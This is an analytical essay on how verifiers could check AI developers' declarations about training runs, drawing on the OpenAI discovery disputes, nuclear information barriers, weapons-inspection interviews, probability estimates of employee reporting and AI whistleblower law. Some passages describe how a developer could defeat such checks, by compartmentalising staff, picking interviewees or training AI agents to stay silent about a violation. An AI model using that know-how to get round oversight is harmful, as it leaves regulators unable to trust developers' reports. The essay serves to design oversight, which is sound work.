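Much of the wording is the same in all three documents, which suggests that a verifier could write one set of rules for employee visits and reuse most of it for every developer. Writing the rules before a dispute arises would save time. OpenAI says it first made its training data available in early June 2024, but the newspapers didn't start inspecting it until October, after the two sides had agreed on a protocol.

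Plaintiffs have also obtained access to other things a declaration would cover. The News Plaintiffs (2025), a group of newspapers and other publishers, reported that they had inspected OpenAI's commercial models and asked for access to one of Microsoft's. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a court ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to give a group of authors a complete training dataset, and the two sides had to file a security plan for it under seal. Later that year, according to the News Plaintiffs (2025), the New York court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs without identifying details, and OpenAI asked it to reconsider.

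The court orders show that AI developers can open highly secret material to outsiders under supervision, at least when a court can force them to. The orders set out rules but don't count leaks, so they don't establish how well the secrets stayed protected. The inspectors were also lawyers and experts working for the plaintiffs, so a developer could complain about them to the judge but couldn't fire them.

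### When the developer runs the inspection

In a joint letter with OpenAI dated 1 November 2024, the newspapers said their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days inspecting OpenAI's data. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone, and accused OpenAI of shutting down searches and of refusing, delaying or botching the installation of their software. They had still found millions of their works in the data.

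OpenAI replied in the same letter that searching several hundred terabytes of text in a lawsuit was unprecedented. It had built a special computing environment and installed hundreds of software tools. It blamed the newspapers' consultants for overwhelming the file system with badly formed searches, and pointed out that several other groups of plaintiffs had inspected the data without such trouble.

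The letter shows how much control a host has, though it doesn't settle who was right. OpenAI could decide which tools the inspectors used. It also based its explanation of the failures partly on its own investigation, so it may have been able to see some of what the inspectors were doing. If the engineer searched a system like this, her employer might find out what she was looking for. The overseen computer would be safer for her, although it could hold only a tiny fraction of the training data.

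Two weeks later, according to Austin (2024), OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger ones) that OpenAI had given the inspectors. The inspectors had by then spent over 150 hours searching since the beginning of November. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the plaintiffs couldn't use it to work out where their articles appeared in the training sets.

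In the letter that MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes, the publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI rejected their account. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reported that by late November the two sides were arguing about whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or only reformatted it in a way that let the plaintiffs repeat their searches.

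Accidents like this are one reason to keep inspection results off the developer's computers. If the developer's machine failed on the evening of the employee session, the verifier would still have its hash and its notes of the engineer's account.

### What a witness added

The newspapers' later complaints are more serious. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the judge that it didn't have tools to search its training data efficiently, and that searching it would take either side a very long time. In a motion for sanctions filed in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was untrue. They say OpenAI had been able to search the data all along and had already looked for their articles.

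The plaintiffs say they learned this in April 2026 from a witness OpenAI had designated to speak for the company. He was testifying for the second time. According to the motion, the court had ordered him to testify again after finding him badly prepared at his first session, where he had also wrongly been kept from answering relevant questions. By the plaintiffs' count, the motion followed at least fourteen earlier motions and eleven hearings.

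These are one side's accusations, and the witness's most important answers are redacted in the public copy of the motion. If the accusations are true, people inspected the data for a long time without discovering what tools and searches OpenAI already had, while an insider could answer when lawyers asked him. The engineer in the guarded room might help in the same way, by telling the verifier about records or computing jobs that the developer hadn't offered for inspection.

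The witness's situation was very different from hers, though, because he spoke on the company's behalf and the company was responsible for preparing him. Lawyers can also question other staff, and the *Deposition Protocol* (2025) for the combined OpenAI cases counts both current and former employees as OpenAI witnesses. These witnesses answer under oath, so lying can be a crime. But the company's lawyers normally attend and receive a transcript, so an employee can't contradict the company in secret.

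Courts partly make up for this with their power over the company. The newspapers have asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on certain evidence, to instruct the jury about what the missing material would have shown, and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs. A verifier with similar powers could rely less on any one person's courage. A verifier under a treaty would probably have less power over a major state, so it would depend more on employees who could speak privately.

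### Measuring a warhead without seeing its design

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem that involves inspecting objects instead of questioning witnesses. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that the objects it presents are real warheads. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a detector can measure. But a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

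An *information barrier* takes the measurement, analyses it inside a closed device and shows the inspectors only pass or fail, for example with a green or red light. One method compares the measurement with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host country can't safely let the inspectors see the template either, so the template has to stay inside the barrier or under joint seal.

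Both sides must trust this device. The host worries that it might secretly store the measurement, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch could make a dummy pass. Whichever side builds the device, the other has reason to be suspicious. A modern processor is also too complicated for anyone to check every part. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has about 80 billion transistors.

In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser suggested using a processor so old that nobody could have sabotaged it with weapons inspections in mind. Their prototype uses the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have already reconstructed its circuits from photographs. Since many old chips are still around, each side could also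 buy its own and compare them.

The prototype measures gamma rays with a sodium iodide detector and checks them against a template. Kütt and Glaser demonstrated it with laboratory radiation sources. Their demonstration is good evidence that a 1970s processor can do the necessary calculations, but much weaker evidence that two nuclear powers would accept the device, because neither had to trust it with a secret.

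The same approach might help with the overseen computer, where the two sides would otherwise argue about who supplies the machine. The 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory at a time, but a list of projects would fit easily. The chip could probably hash a few pages of text within a minute or so. But a large body of training code wouldn't fit, and the chip couldn't run a modern language model. For those tasks, the developer and the verifier would still need to trust newer chips.

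If the warhead used as the template is a dummy, the device will approve other dummies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing that warhead at random from deployed missiles, because a country is unlikely to rely on missiles armed with dummies. AI evaluations have a similar problem, and inspectors could compare a declared model's answers with those that paying customers receive. They couldn't do this for a model that the developer uses only internally.

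### Interviews under treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, which Scher cites as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. But the treaty's verification annex requires representatives of the inspected state to be present, and they can object to questions they consider irrelevant to the inspection. If the chief inspector insists that a question is relevant, the state receives it in writing and has to reply.

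Such an interview can establish how a plant works or explain a confusing document, and a false answer might conflict with physical evidence. It offers little to a chemist who wants to reveal that the state is lying, because an official will hear her. The convention is therefore a precedent for letting foreign inspectors talk to staff, but not for the private conversation that the employee session requires. The convention also gives states a way to stop inspectors from seeking trade secrets. The agreed list of questions in the RAND proposal would do the same without an official in the room.

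The convention also provides for challenge inspections, a stronger tool that lets a state request an inspection at short notice of any facility in another member state. Scher notes that the inspected state has no right to refuse, but that nobody has ever used the procedure. For an AI verifier, a formal right to inspect may therefore be weak evidence that governments would be willing to use it.

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone they chose, in private and at a place of their choice. They could take people and their families out of the country so that no Iraqi official would be present. Many Iraqi scientists still asked to record the interview or to have an official with them. The press called these officials "minders".

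On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector in Iraq, told the Security Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews. Only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq seemed to be encouraging people not to ask for minders or recordings, but Blix warned that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside the country. He planned to request interviews abroad. The invasion began less than two weeks later, so the inspectors had little time to find out whether this would work better.

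Judging by these numbers, offering privacy isn't enough. A scientist who met the inspectors alone could be accused of disloyalty whatever he said, whereas a minder or a recording could prove he had said nothing wrong. An AI engineer might have the same worry about a voluntary meeting with a verifier. Requiring every member of her team to attend one would help, but only if the rules also banned recordings, because her employer could otherwise demand one as proof of what she had said.

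Treating the refusals to speak alone as a sign of guilt would also have been a mistake. After the invasion, American investigators searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Those who refused may have feared their government, distrusted the inspectors, or had nothing to report. The verifier of an AI declaration should be similarly careful about inferring guilt when an engineer reads a list and gives short, nervous answers.

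Lie detectors don't solve this problem. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel, although scientists haven't established that the tests are a reliable way to screen people. He thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help interviewers but warn that people could abuse it. An honest employee who is afraid of her employer might look deceptive on a test that measures stress. It seems more useful to compare what she says with the records at the overseen computer.

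### Inspectors who stay

All these visits are brief, and the developer or state can prepare for many of them. Inspectors who work at a site every day can learn what is normal there and notice changes. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They observe daily operations and check whether the plant follows the rules. He proposes similar full-time auditors for AI developers and other organisations that might break limits on research.

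Resident inspectors could make it easier for employees to speak. Talking to an inspector who has eaten in the same canteen for two years attracts less attention than going to the verifier's office. American nuclear rules also generally prohibit plant staff from warning others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. But a resident inspector offers less protection than the guarded room, because colleagues may remember who talked to the inspector.

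A power plant also differs from an AI developer in that much of what matters is physical, so an inspector can check whether a pump is running or a valve is shut. At an AI company, she might walk past the engineer's desk every day without learning that the team had put pathogen sequences back into the training data. To find out, she would need to get access to the data or talk to someone who knew. The commission can also order a dangerous plant to shut down, so its inspectors' findings carry weight even when the owner disagrees.

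Giving an auditor that kind of access would worry an AI developer more than it worries most plant owners. A power company's safety records may be sensitive, but they rarely let a rival quickly copy its whole business. The developer might ask for limits like those on experts in patent cases, including a say in choosing the auditor and restrictions on where the auditor works afterwards.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. As of early October, the pledges are evidence of what the two companies say they will accept, but not yet of how well it works. The evaluators' usefulness for checking declarations depends largely on whether they can choose whom to talk to and do so without a manager present. Employees would also need to know what the evaluators may pass on to the company. An engineer worried about a false test score would take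 a serious risk by telling an evaluator whose contract let the developer read every report before its release.

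## How many employees would have to notice: a probability estimate

An evaluator stationed inside a company, like a verifier in a guarded room, hears about a false declaration only if somebody who knows it is false reports it. One report may be enough to start an inquiry. The chance of getting a report depends on how many people know and how likely each of them is to come forward.

Suppose *n* employees know enough to recognise that a declaration is false, and each has the same chance *p* of noticing and reporting it. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reports is

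1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody seems to have measured *p* for employees who check AI declarations, so every value used here is an assumption. For *n*, one possible starting point is the 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4. If all 287 knew that a declaration was false and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only ten people knew, that chance would be 10 per cent, but it would rise to 89 per cent if each of them had a 20 per cent chance of reporting.

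The same formula gives the number of informed employees a verifier would need.

| Assumed chance that each informed employee reports | Employees needed for a 50 per cent chance of a report | Employees needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 2,302 |
| 1 per cent | 69 | 230 |
| 5 per cent | 14 | 45 |
| 20 per cent | 4 | 11 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 4 |

When *p* is small, doubling it helps about as much as doubling the number of people who know. The verifier has little control over how many people worked on a training run, but it can raise *p* by making visits private and routine.

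An engineer will report the false line only if she comes to the session, her extract includes the line, she notices it, and she is willing to say so. If the chances of these are 80, 50, 50 and 20 per cent, then *p* is only 4 per cent.

### Estimates from secrets that came out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to examine whether large groups could have kept secrets such as a faked moon landing. He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed: the PRISM surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis study, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated *p* from that assumption, how long the secret had lasted, and how many people might have known.

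He estimated the chance of exposure per person per year at about four in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 2.5 in 10,000 for the FBI. At these rates, 287 informed people would have between a 0.1 and a 7 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration within a year, far below 94 per cent.

But Grimes meant these as lower bounds. He counted all 30,000 NSA staff as if they had known about PRISM. For the FBI he counted 500 people, although only 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, the same calculation would give about 0.4 per cent a year, 18 times his figure. However, he could only use secrets that came out, which he acknowledges might make his estimates of *p* too high.

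His formula also treats the yearly probability of a leak as a rate, so it gives even an unlimited number of insiders only a 63 per cent chance of exposing a secret in the first year. This hardly matters when the yearly probability is small. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a different error, which affected groups that grow or shrink, and left his conclusions unchanged.

The people in these scandals had to come forward on their own initiative. Answering a verifier's questions in private is easier, so *p* could be much higher for an employee who is interviewed that way. But a developer that expects the questions can prepare for them, which would lower *p*.

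### When people don't decide independently

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* applies the same model and treats leaks as independent events. That is doubtful for a team of engineers who have the same manager, own stock in the same company and saw what happened to the last person who complained, because if one of them is too frightened to speak, the others probably are too.

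This can change the result considerably. In each row below, 287 people know about the falsehood, and each has, on average, a 1 per cent chance of reporting it.

| What the employees have in common | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each has a 1 per cent chance | 94 per cent |
| A 1 in 2 chance that management has silenced everyone; otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance | 50 per cent |
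| A 9 in 10 chance that management has silenced everyone; otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance | 10 per cent |

In the last row, 287 people give the verifier about the same chance of a report as ten independent people would. A shared influence of this kind can't raise the chance above 94 per cent if the average stays the same. When people are willing to talk, the verifier gets many reports but needs only one, so the extra reports don't make up for the times when it gets none.

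The extract is another shared influence. A developer that leaves the false line out of one engineer's extract has probably left it out of everyone's. The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated visits, because somebody who kept quiet in January will probably keep quiet in April.

The number of people who know can also change how each of them behaves. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, 2019) ran a laboratory game in which one player divided a pot of money and only some of the others, the insiders, knew how big it was. When only one insider could reveal the truth, close to 60 per cent did. When a second insider could also reveal it, and insiders gained nothing by doing so, only 20 per cent of insiders did. If two insiders decide independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report is 36 per cent, so the outsiders would have been more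 likely to learn the truth with one insider than with two.

The drop disappeared when insiders gained money by revealing the truth, which somewhat supports paying rewards. But a verifier can't infer what *p* would be at an AI company from a game with small stakes.

Psychologists have seen something similar in emergencies, where people may be less likely to help when others are present. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) models this as a fear of public embarrassment, and finds that the chance that anyone helps can fall as the crowd grows. Much of the data would also fit a simpler account, in which each person's chance of acting is inversely proportional to group size. If one informed employee had a 60 per cent chance of reporting and each of 287 had 1/287 of that, the chance of at least one report would fall to 45 per cent. Most of the studies compare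 only two or three group sizes, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

Private visits should weaken both effects. Nobody is watching the engineer, and the verifier asks her directly, so she can stay silent only by giving a false or evasive answer. She could still tell herself that a colleague will mention the pathogen sequences, so the verifier might tell every visitor that it can't count on anyone else to speak up.

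Independence matters just as much when a verifier combines employees with technical checks. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent. Even an independent employee check that misses a violation 90 per cent of the time would cut a 20 per cent chance of escape to 18 per cent. But if the same small group of loyal specialists arranged to get past both checks, the employee check might not reduce that chance at all.

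### False alarms

Employees can also dispute declarations that are true. They misremember dates, confuse two projects or don't recognise an official name. If each of 287 people wrongly disputes a true declaration 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁸⁷ ≈ 76 per cent

A verifier that checked 20 true declarations a year would therefore get a mistaken objection to about 15 of them. If it could cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, perhaps by letting people reread the line and reconsider, the chance of a mistaken objection to each declaration would fall to 25 per cent.

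With so many false alarms, knowing that someone has objected is only weak evidence that a declaration is false. Suppose 5 per cent of declarations are false and, when one is, all 287 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. Learning that there was at least one objection then raises the probability that the declaration is false from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

If the verifier acted only on four or more objections, it would respond to about 6 per cent of true declarations instead of 76 per cent. But it would also miss 38 per cent of the false ones, even in this favourable case where everyone knows. And if only three people knew about a violation, it could never receive four correct objections.

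What the objections are about matters more than how many there are. Suppose the declaration has 100 lines and a mistaken employee is equally likely to dispute any of them. The chance that two mistaken employees dispute the same line is then only about 1 per cent. Two engineers who separately dispute the same line are therefore much stronger evidence of a false declaration than four who dispute unrelated lines. But mistakes may also cluster. If the developer lists a project under a name that only managers use, ten honest engineers might all report it missing.

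A second witness may also be hard to find. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models reporting in Britain's National Health Service as a repeated game between a whistleblower, managers and a group of colleagues. Colleagues who back up a report expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may withhold support even if they privately believe it. In the model, protecting jobs can increase the number of reports without increasing how often anyone confirms them. Colleagues can also build up a documented competing account that makes the first report look unreliable.

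This theory is about hospitals, but the engineer's colleagues could face the same problem. Whoever loaded the pathogen sequences in week eight would incriminate themselves by confirming her story. A verifier could offer leniency to colleagues who confirm it, and shouldn't treat silence from the others as strong evidence against her.

A single objection should therefore start an inquiry, because a well-hidden violation may never produce a second objection, but it is too likely to be a mistake to count as proof. The first step has to take little effort, since most inquiries will end with an innocent explanation. Frequent inquiries also help employees, because if the verifier asks awkward questions about three-quarters of true declarations, the developer can infer little from such a question about whether somebody has exposed a real violation.

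### How many people work on a model

Baker and colleagues counted the names in the contributor lists that three developers published with models released in 2023 and 2024. The table adds A.X K1, a Korean language model, using the contributor list in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The last column assumes that every contributor knows about the falsehood, decides independently whether to report it and has a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

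| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 94 per cent |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 99.5 per cent |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | Over 99.9 per cent |
| A.X K1 | 25 | 60 | 45 per cent |

The three older counts are out of date, and they were never strictly comparable because each developer decided for itself who counted as a contributor or a core contributor. OpenAI's list appears to leave out the Microsoft staff who supported the infrastructure for training GPT-4, and all three lists probably omit people who built data centres, worked for suppliers or developed products. Google's Gemini figure may be higher partly because Google was more inclusive about whom it credited.

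Newer lists vary just as much. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* by Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues (2026), on a family of Google models, lists 88 names alphabetically up to "Hauth", so the total is probably well over a hundred. One of them is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and may know a great deal about the company's plans but very little about which files were used in a given week of training.

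Lists that divide people by task are more useful. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a group of open-source language models, names the core contributors for each stage of the training data. It lists 11 for pre-training (the long first phase), 17 for mid-training and 30 for post-training. Because many people worked on more than one stage, the lists contain only 35 different people, seven of whom appear on all three.

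If the false line concerned pre-training data, those 11 people would be the most likely to know. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent. The same person led the pre-training and mid-training data work, so the people on those two lists shared a boss. This is one project, and a company with a larger model may have a larger data team, but 11 still seems a more realistic starting point than 287 for a declaration about training data.

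### Compartmentalization and the choice of visitors

A developer that wants to hide something can reduce the number of employees who know about it even further. Grimes suspects that successful secrets survive mainly because few people know them, and less because those people are unusually discreet. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, a developer that wants to keep the overall risk below 5 per cent can tell at most five people. If each has a 20 per cent chance, telling even one person exceeds that limit.

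Some work is hard to confine to a few people. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and the chips are tested for anomalies. At an AI developer, one engineer with the right permissions may be able to add files to a training run alone. The same rule could therefore be much easier to check with employees at a chip factory than at an AI developer.

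Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about employee checks when the stakes are high. A state can hide the activity from the people who will meet the verifier, fill sensitive posts with loyal staff, or privately threaten employees and their families. The verifier could ask the state to document its hiring rules and restrictions on staff, but can't rule out secret loyalty tests. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. AI companies seem to fall between the two, because they guard their secrets closely but their engineers can usually resign and find work elsewhere.

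The chance of a report also depends heavily on who visits. Suppose ten of 287 employees know about a violation and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it if they visit. If everyone visits, the chance of a report is 89 per cent. If the verifier picks 60 people at random, it will probably include one or two of the ten, but the chance drops to about 35 per cent. If the developer picks the 60, it can leave out all ten, which reduces the chance to zero.

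The verifier should either see everyone on the relevant team or choose whom to see. Either way, it needs a complete staff list. Checking publications and asking people about their jobs can expose impostors, but these methods are less useful for finding out who is missing. Records of who changed the code or opened the training data would be better, if the developer can't alter them. The verifier could also ask the employees it sees whom they worked with. If they named 50 colleagues and only 45 were on the developer's list, about a tenth of the team might be missing from it. This wouldn't uncover a secret group that those employees had never met.

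The verifier may not need the developer's list to find some specialists. Deceiving verification hardware would probably take experts in breaking hardware security, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good work of this kind and that they know each other. The academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could approach most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report.

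Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious arrangement in which a designated group makes regular private visits and is guaranteed to know certain facts about the developer's compliance. They suggest that controls on digital systems might show who had seen which information and when. For example, a rule could require the training system to send every change in the data to 15 named engineers. The developer could not then limit this knowledge to two or three people without breaking another rule.

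To protect secrets, each member might send only a yes or no, and both sides would see only the combined result. That result would be hard to interpret because, with 287 people and the error rate assumed earlier, even a true declaration would produce three or more objections about 17 per cent of the time. Neither side would know which line anyone had disputed, so the verifier couldn't tell whether people had objected to the same thing.

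### When AI systems do more of the work

All these estimates depend on people doing the work, and AI systems are taking over some of it. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic said Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it used its own models to rate who led the work.

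Neither figure measures how many employees know what goes into a training run. An engineer who tells Claude to rewrite the code that filters out pathogen sequences knows about the change even if she didn't type any of it. But if one engineer supervises work that used to take five, the other four may never hear about it. Suppose automation reduces the number of people who would know about a false statement from 40 to eight. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls from 87 to 34 per cent.

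Baker and colleagues expect that AI developers would still need leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the use of AI systems, even if those systems could do all the engineering. But data-centre staff are much more useful for finding a hidden cluster than for checking a declaration about training data, and the leaders may have ordered the violation. The overseers seem most promising, but they would have to check what the AI systems did rather than just approve a summary.

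Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and that once they can do the research themselves, a secret project needs little besides computing power. But Scher also notes that watching AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than watching people. A verifier might be able to have another AI system search everything an AI agent did during week eight, even if it could never read an engineer's private messages.

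The agents might also report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour or leave it out, but someone would have to do that, and that person could tell the verifier.

A thousand AI agents would not be independent witnesses, however, if they were copies of one model. A developer that trained the model to ignore a certain violation would stop all of them from reporting it. False alarms would add up too. If each task had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false alarm, 10,000 tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. The reports would also have to leave through a channel that the developer couldn't block or edit, since agents running on the developer's own computers can't go to the verifier in person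 as employees can.

A rule could instead keep enough people informed, for example by requiring a dozen employees who answer to different managers to review every change to the training data, however much of the work AI systems do. If each had a 20 per cent chance of reporting a false declaration and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 93 per cent. The reviews would slow the work down, and a developer might appoint a dozen people it trusts to say nothing.

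## Whether employees speak up: law, records, surveys and cases

Well-informed reviewers are of little use to a verifier if they won't contradict their employer. Laws, records of fraud and a few public disputes give some idea of what encourages employees to speak or deters them. However, most of this evidence concerns people who came forward without being asked.

### What an employee may disclose, and to whom

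California has come closest to a law against false declarations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

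If the engineer's employer falsely said it had removed the pathogen sequences to stop its model from helping to build a biological weapon, the statement would probably break this rule. Leaving a nine-week training run off a list of projects might not break it, because SB 53 doesn't require such a list and the omission may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If a later law required the list, California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported that the list was false.

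The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, explains how the two laws fit together in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 to a government agency, or to someone at the company with the authority to correct it. Employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this includes an engineer who prepares training data, but that shouldn't matter for reporting a false statement, since any employee can report a violation. Contractors have neither protection. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill at a late stage, when they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

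The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the statement is false. If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case is over, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing.

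An employee's report may contain trade secrets, and her employer could normally sue her for disclosing them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she discloses them in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would cover a report to an American regulator. The act doesn't mention inspectors from a treaty organisation or a foreign government, so a treaty would need its own immunity for employees who talk to them.

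A federal bill, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department didn't act, sue in federal court. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies include getting her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect employees who report violations of state AI law. Those violations could include the false statements that SB 53 prohibits.

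Congress hadn't passed the bill by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders were about to release the final version of the defence bill. If it doesn't include the protections and Congress doesn't pass them separately before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, but this needn't hurt the bill's chances because it has sponsors from both parties.

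The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. It requires a reply within seven days and substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. Under the act, a company that gives regulators false information about a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

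| Law | What an employee can report | To whom | Main protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law | False safety statements and other violations; for some staff, also catastrophic dangers | State or federal authorities, or responsible people at the company | Damages and court orders against retaliation | In force |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation | American officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity for disclosing the secret, but no job protection | In force since 2016 |
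| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses and substantial dangers | Federal authorities, Congress or the company | Reinstatement and double back pay | Pending in November 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer | Applies to AI Act breaches from August 2026 |

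### Would good laws make the technology unnecessary?

An engineer who worked on a training run knows what went into it. If she can lawfully tell an official, including any trade secrets, and the official can demand the company's records, building guarded rooms and secure enclaves may seem pointless. Regulators have long handled the secrets of banks and drug companies. A law allowing such reports also covers wrongdoing that nobody thought to include in a declaration, and a government can pass one without solving open problems in computer security. LawAI suggests that an official reporting channel could itself ease companies' worries about their secrets.

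This is a good argument in a country with independent courts and a regulator that companies trust. But the engineer can dispute a statement only if she knows her employer made it. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Developers can also black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, although they must keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't give employees a right to read the summaries or the blacked-out passages, so an employee could go years without learning that the company had misdescribed her work to the state.

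A simple law requiring companies to show each team the lines about its own work would help a great deal. The state would still want a hash to confirm that the team saw the version on file, and it would have to decide whether employees could read the lines without their managers watching. Doing both would recreate much of the overseen computer.

Technology also reduces what the engineer has to disclose. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies steal secrets by hiring each other's staff. Lawmakers therefore have to limit what employees may reveal, and an employee may be unsure where the limits are. If she has the declaration in front of her, she can say which line is wrong without explaining how the company trains its models.

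Legal protection is weakest where the developer answers to a hostile state. The government that filed the false declaration would also control the police and the courts, and it could treat a conversation with a foreign inspector as espionage. A treaty could require it to pass a whistleblower law, but the employee would have to rely on the same government to enforce it. Keeping what she said secret from the government therefore matters much more in this case.

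### What an employee could lose

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements.

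Equity is an unusually large part of pay at AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so an employer can put pressure on them even after they leave. Courts might compensate a whistleblower for lost equity, but Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that taking it away counts as retaliation.

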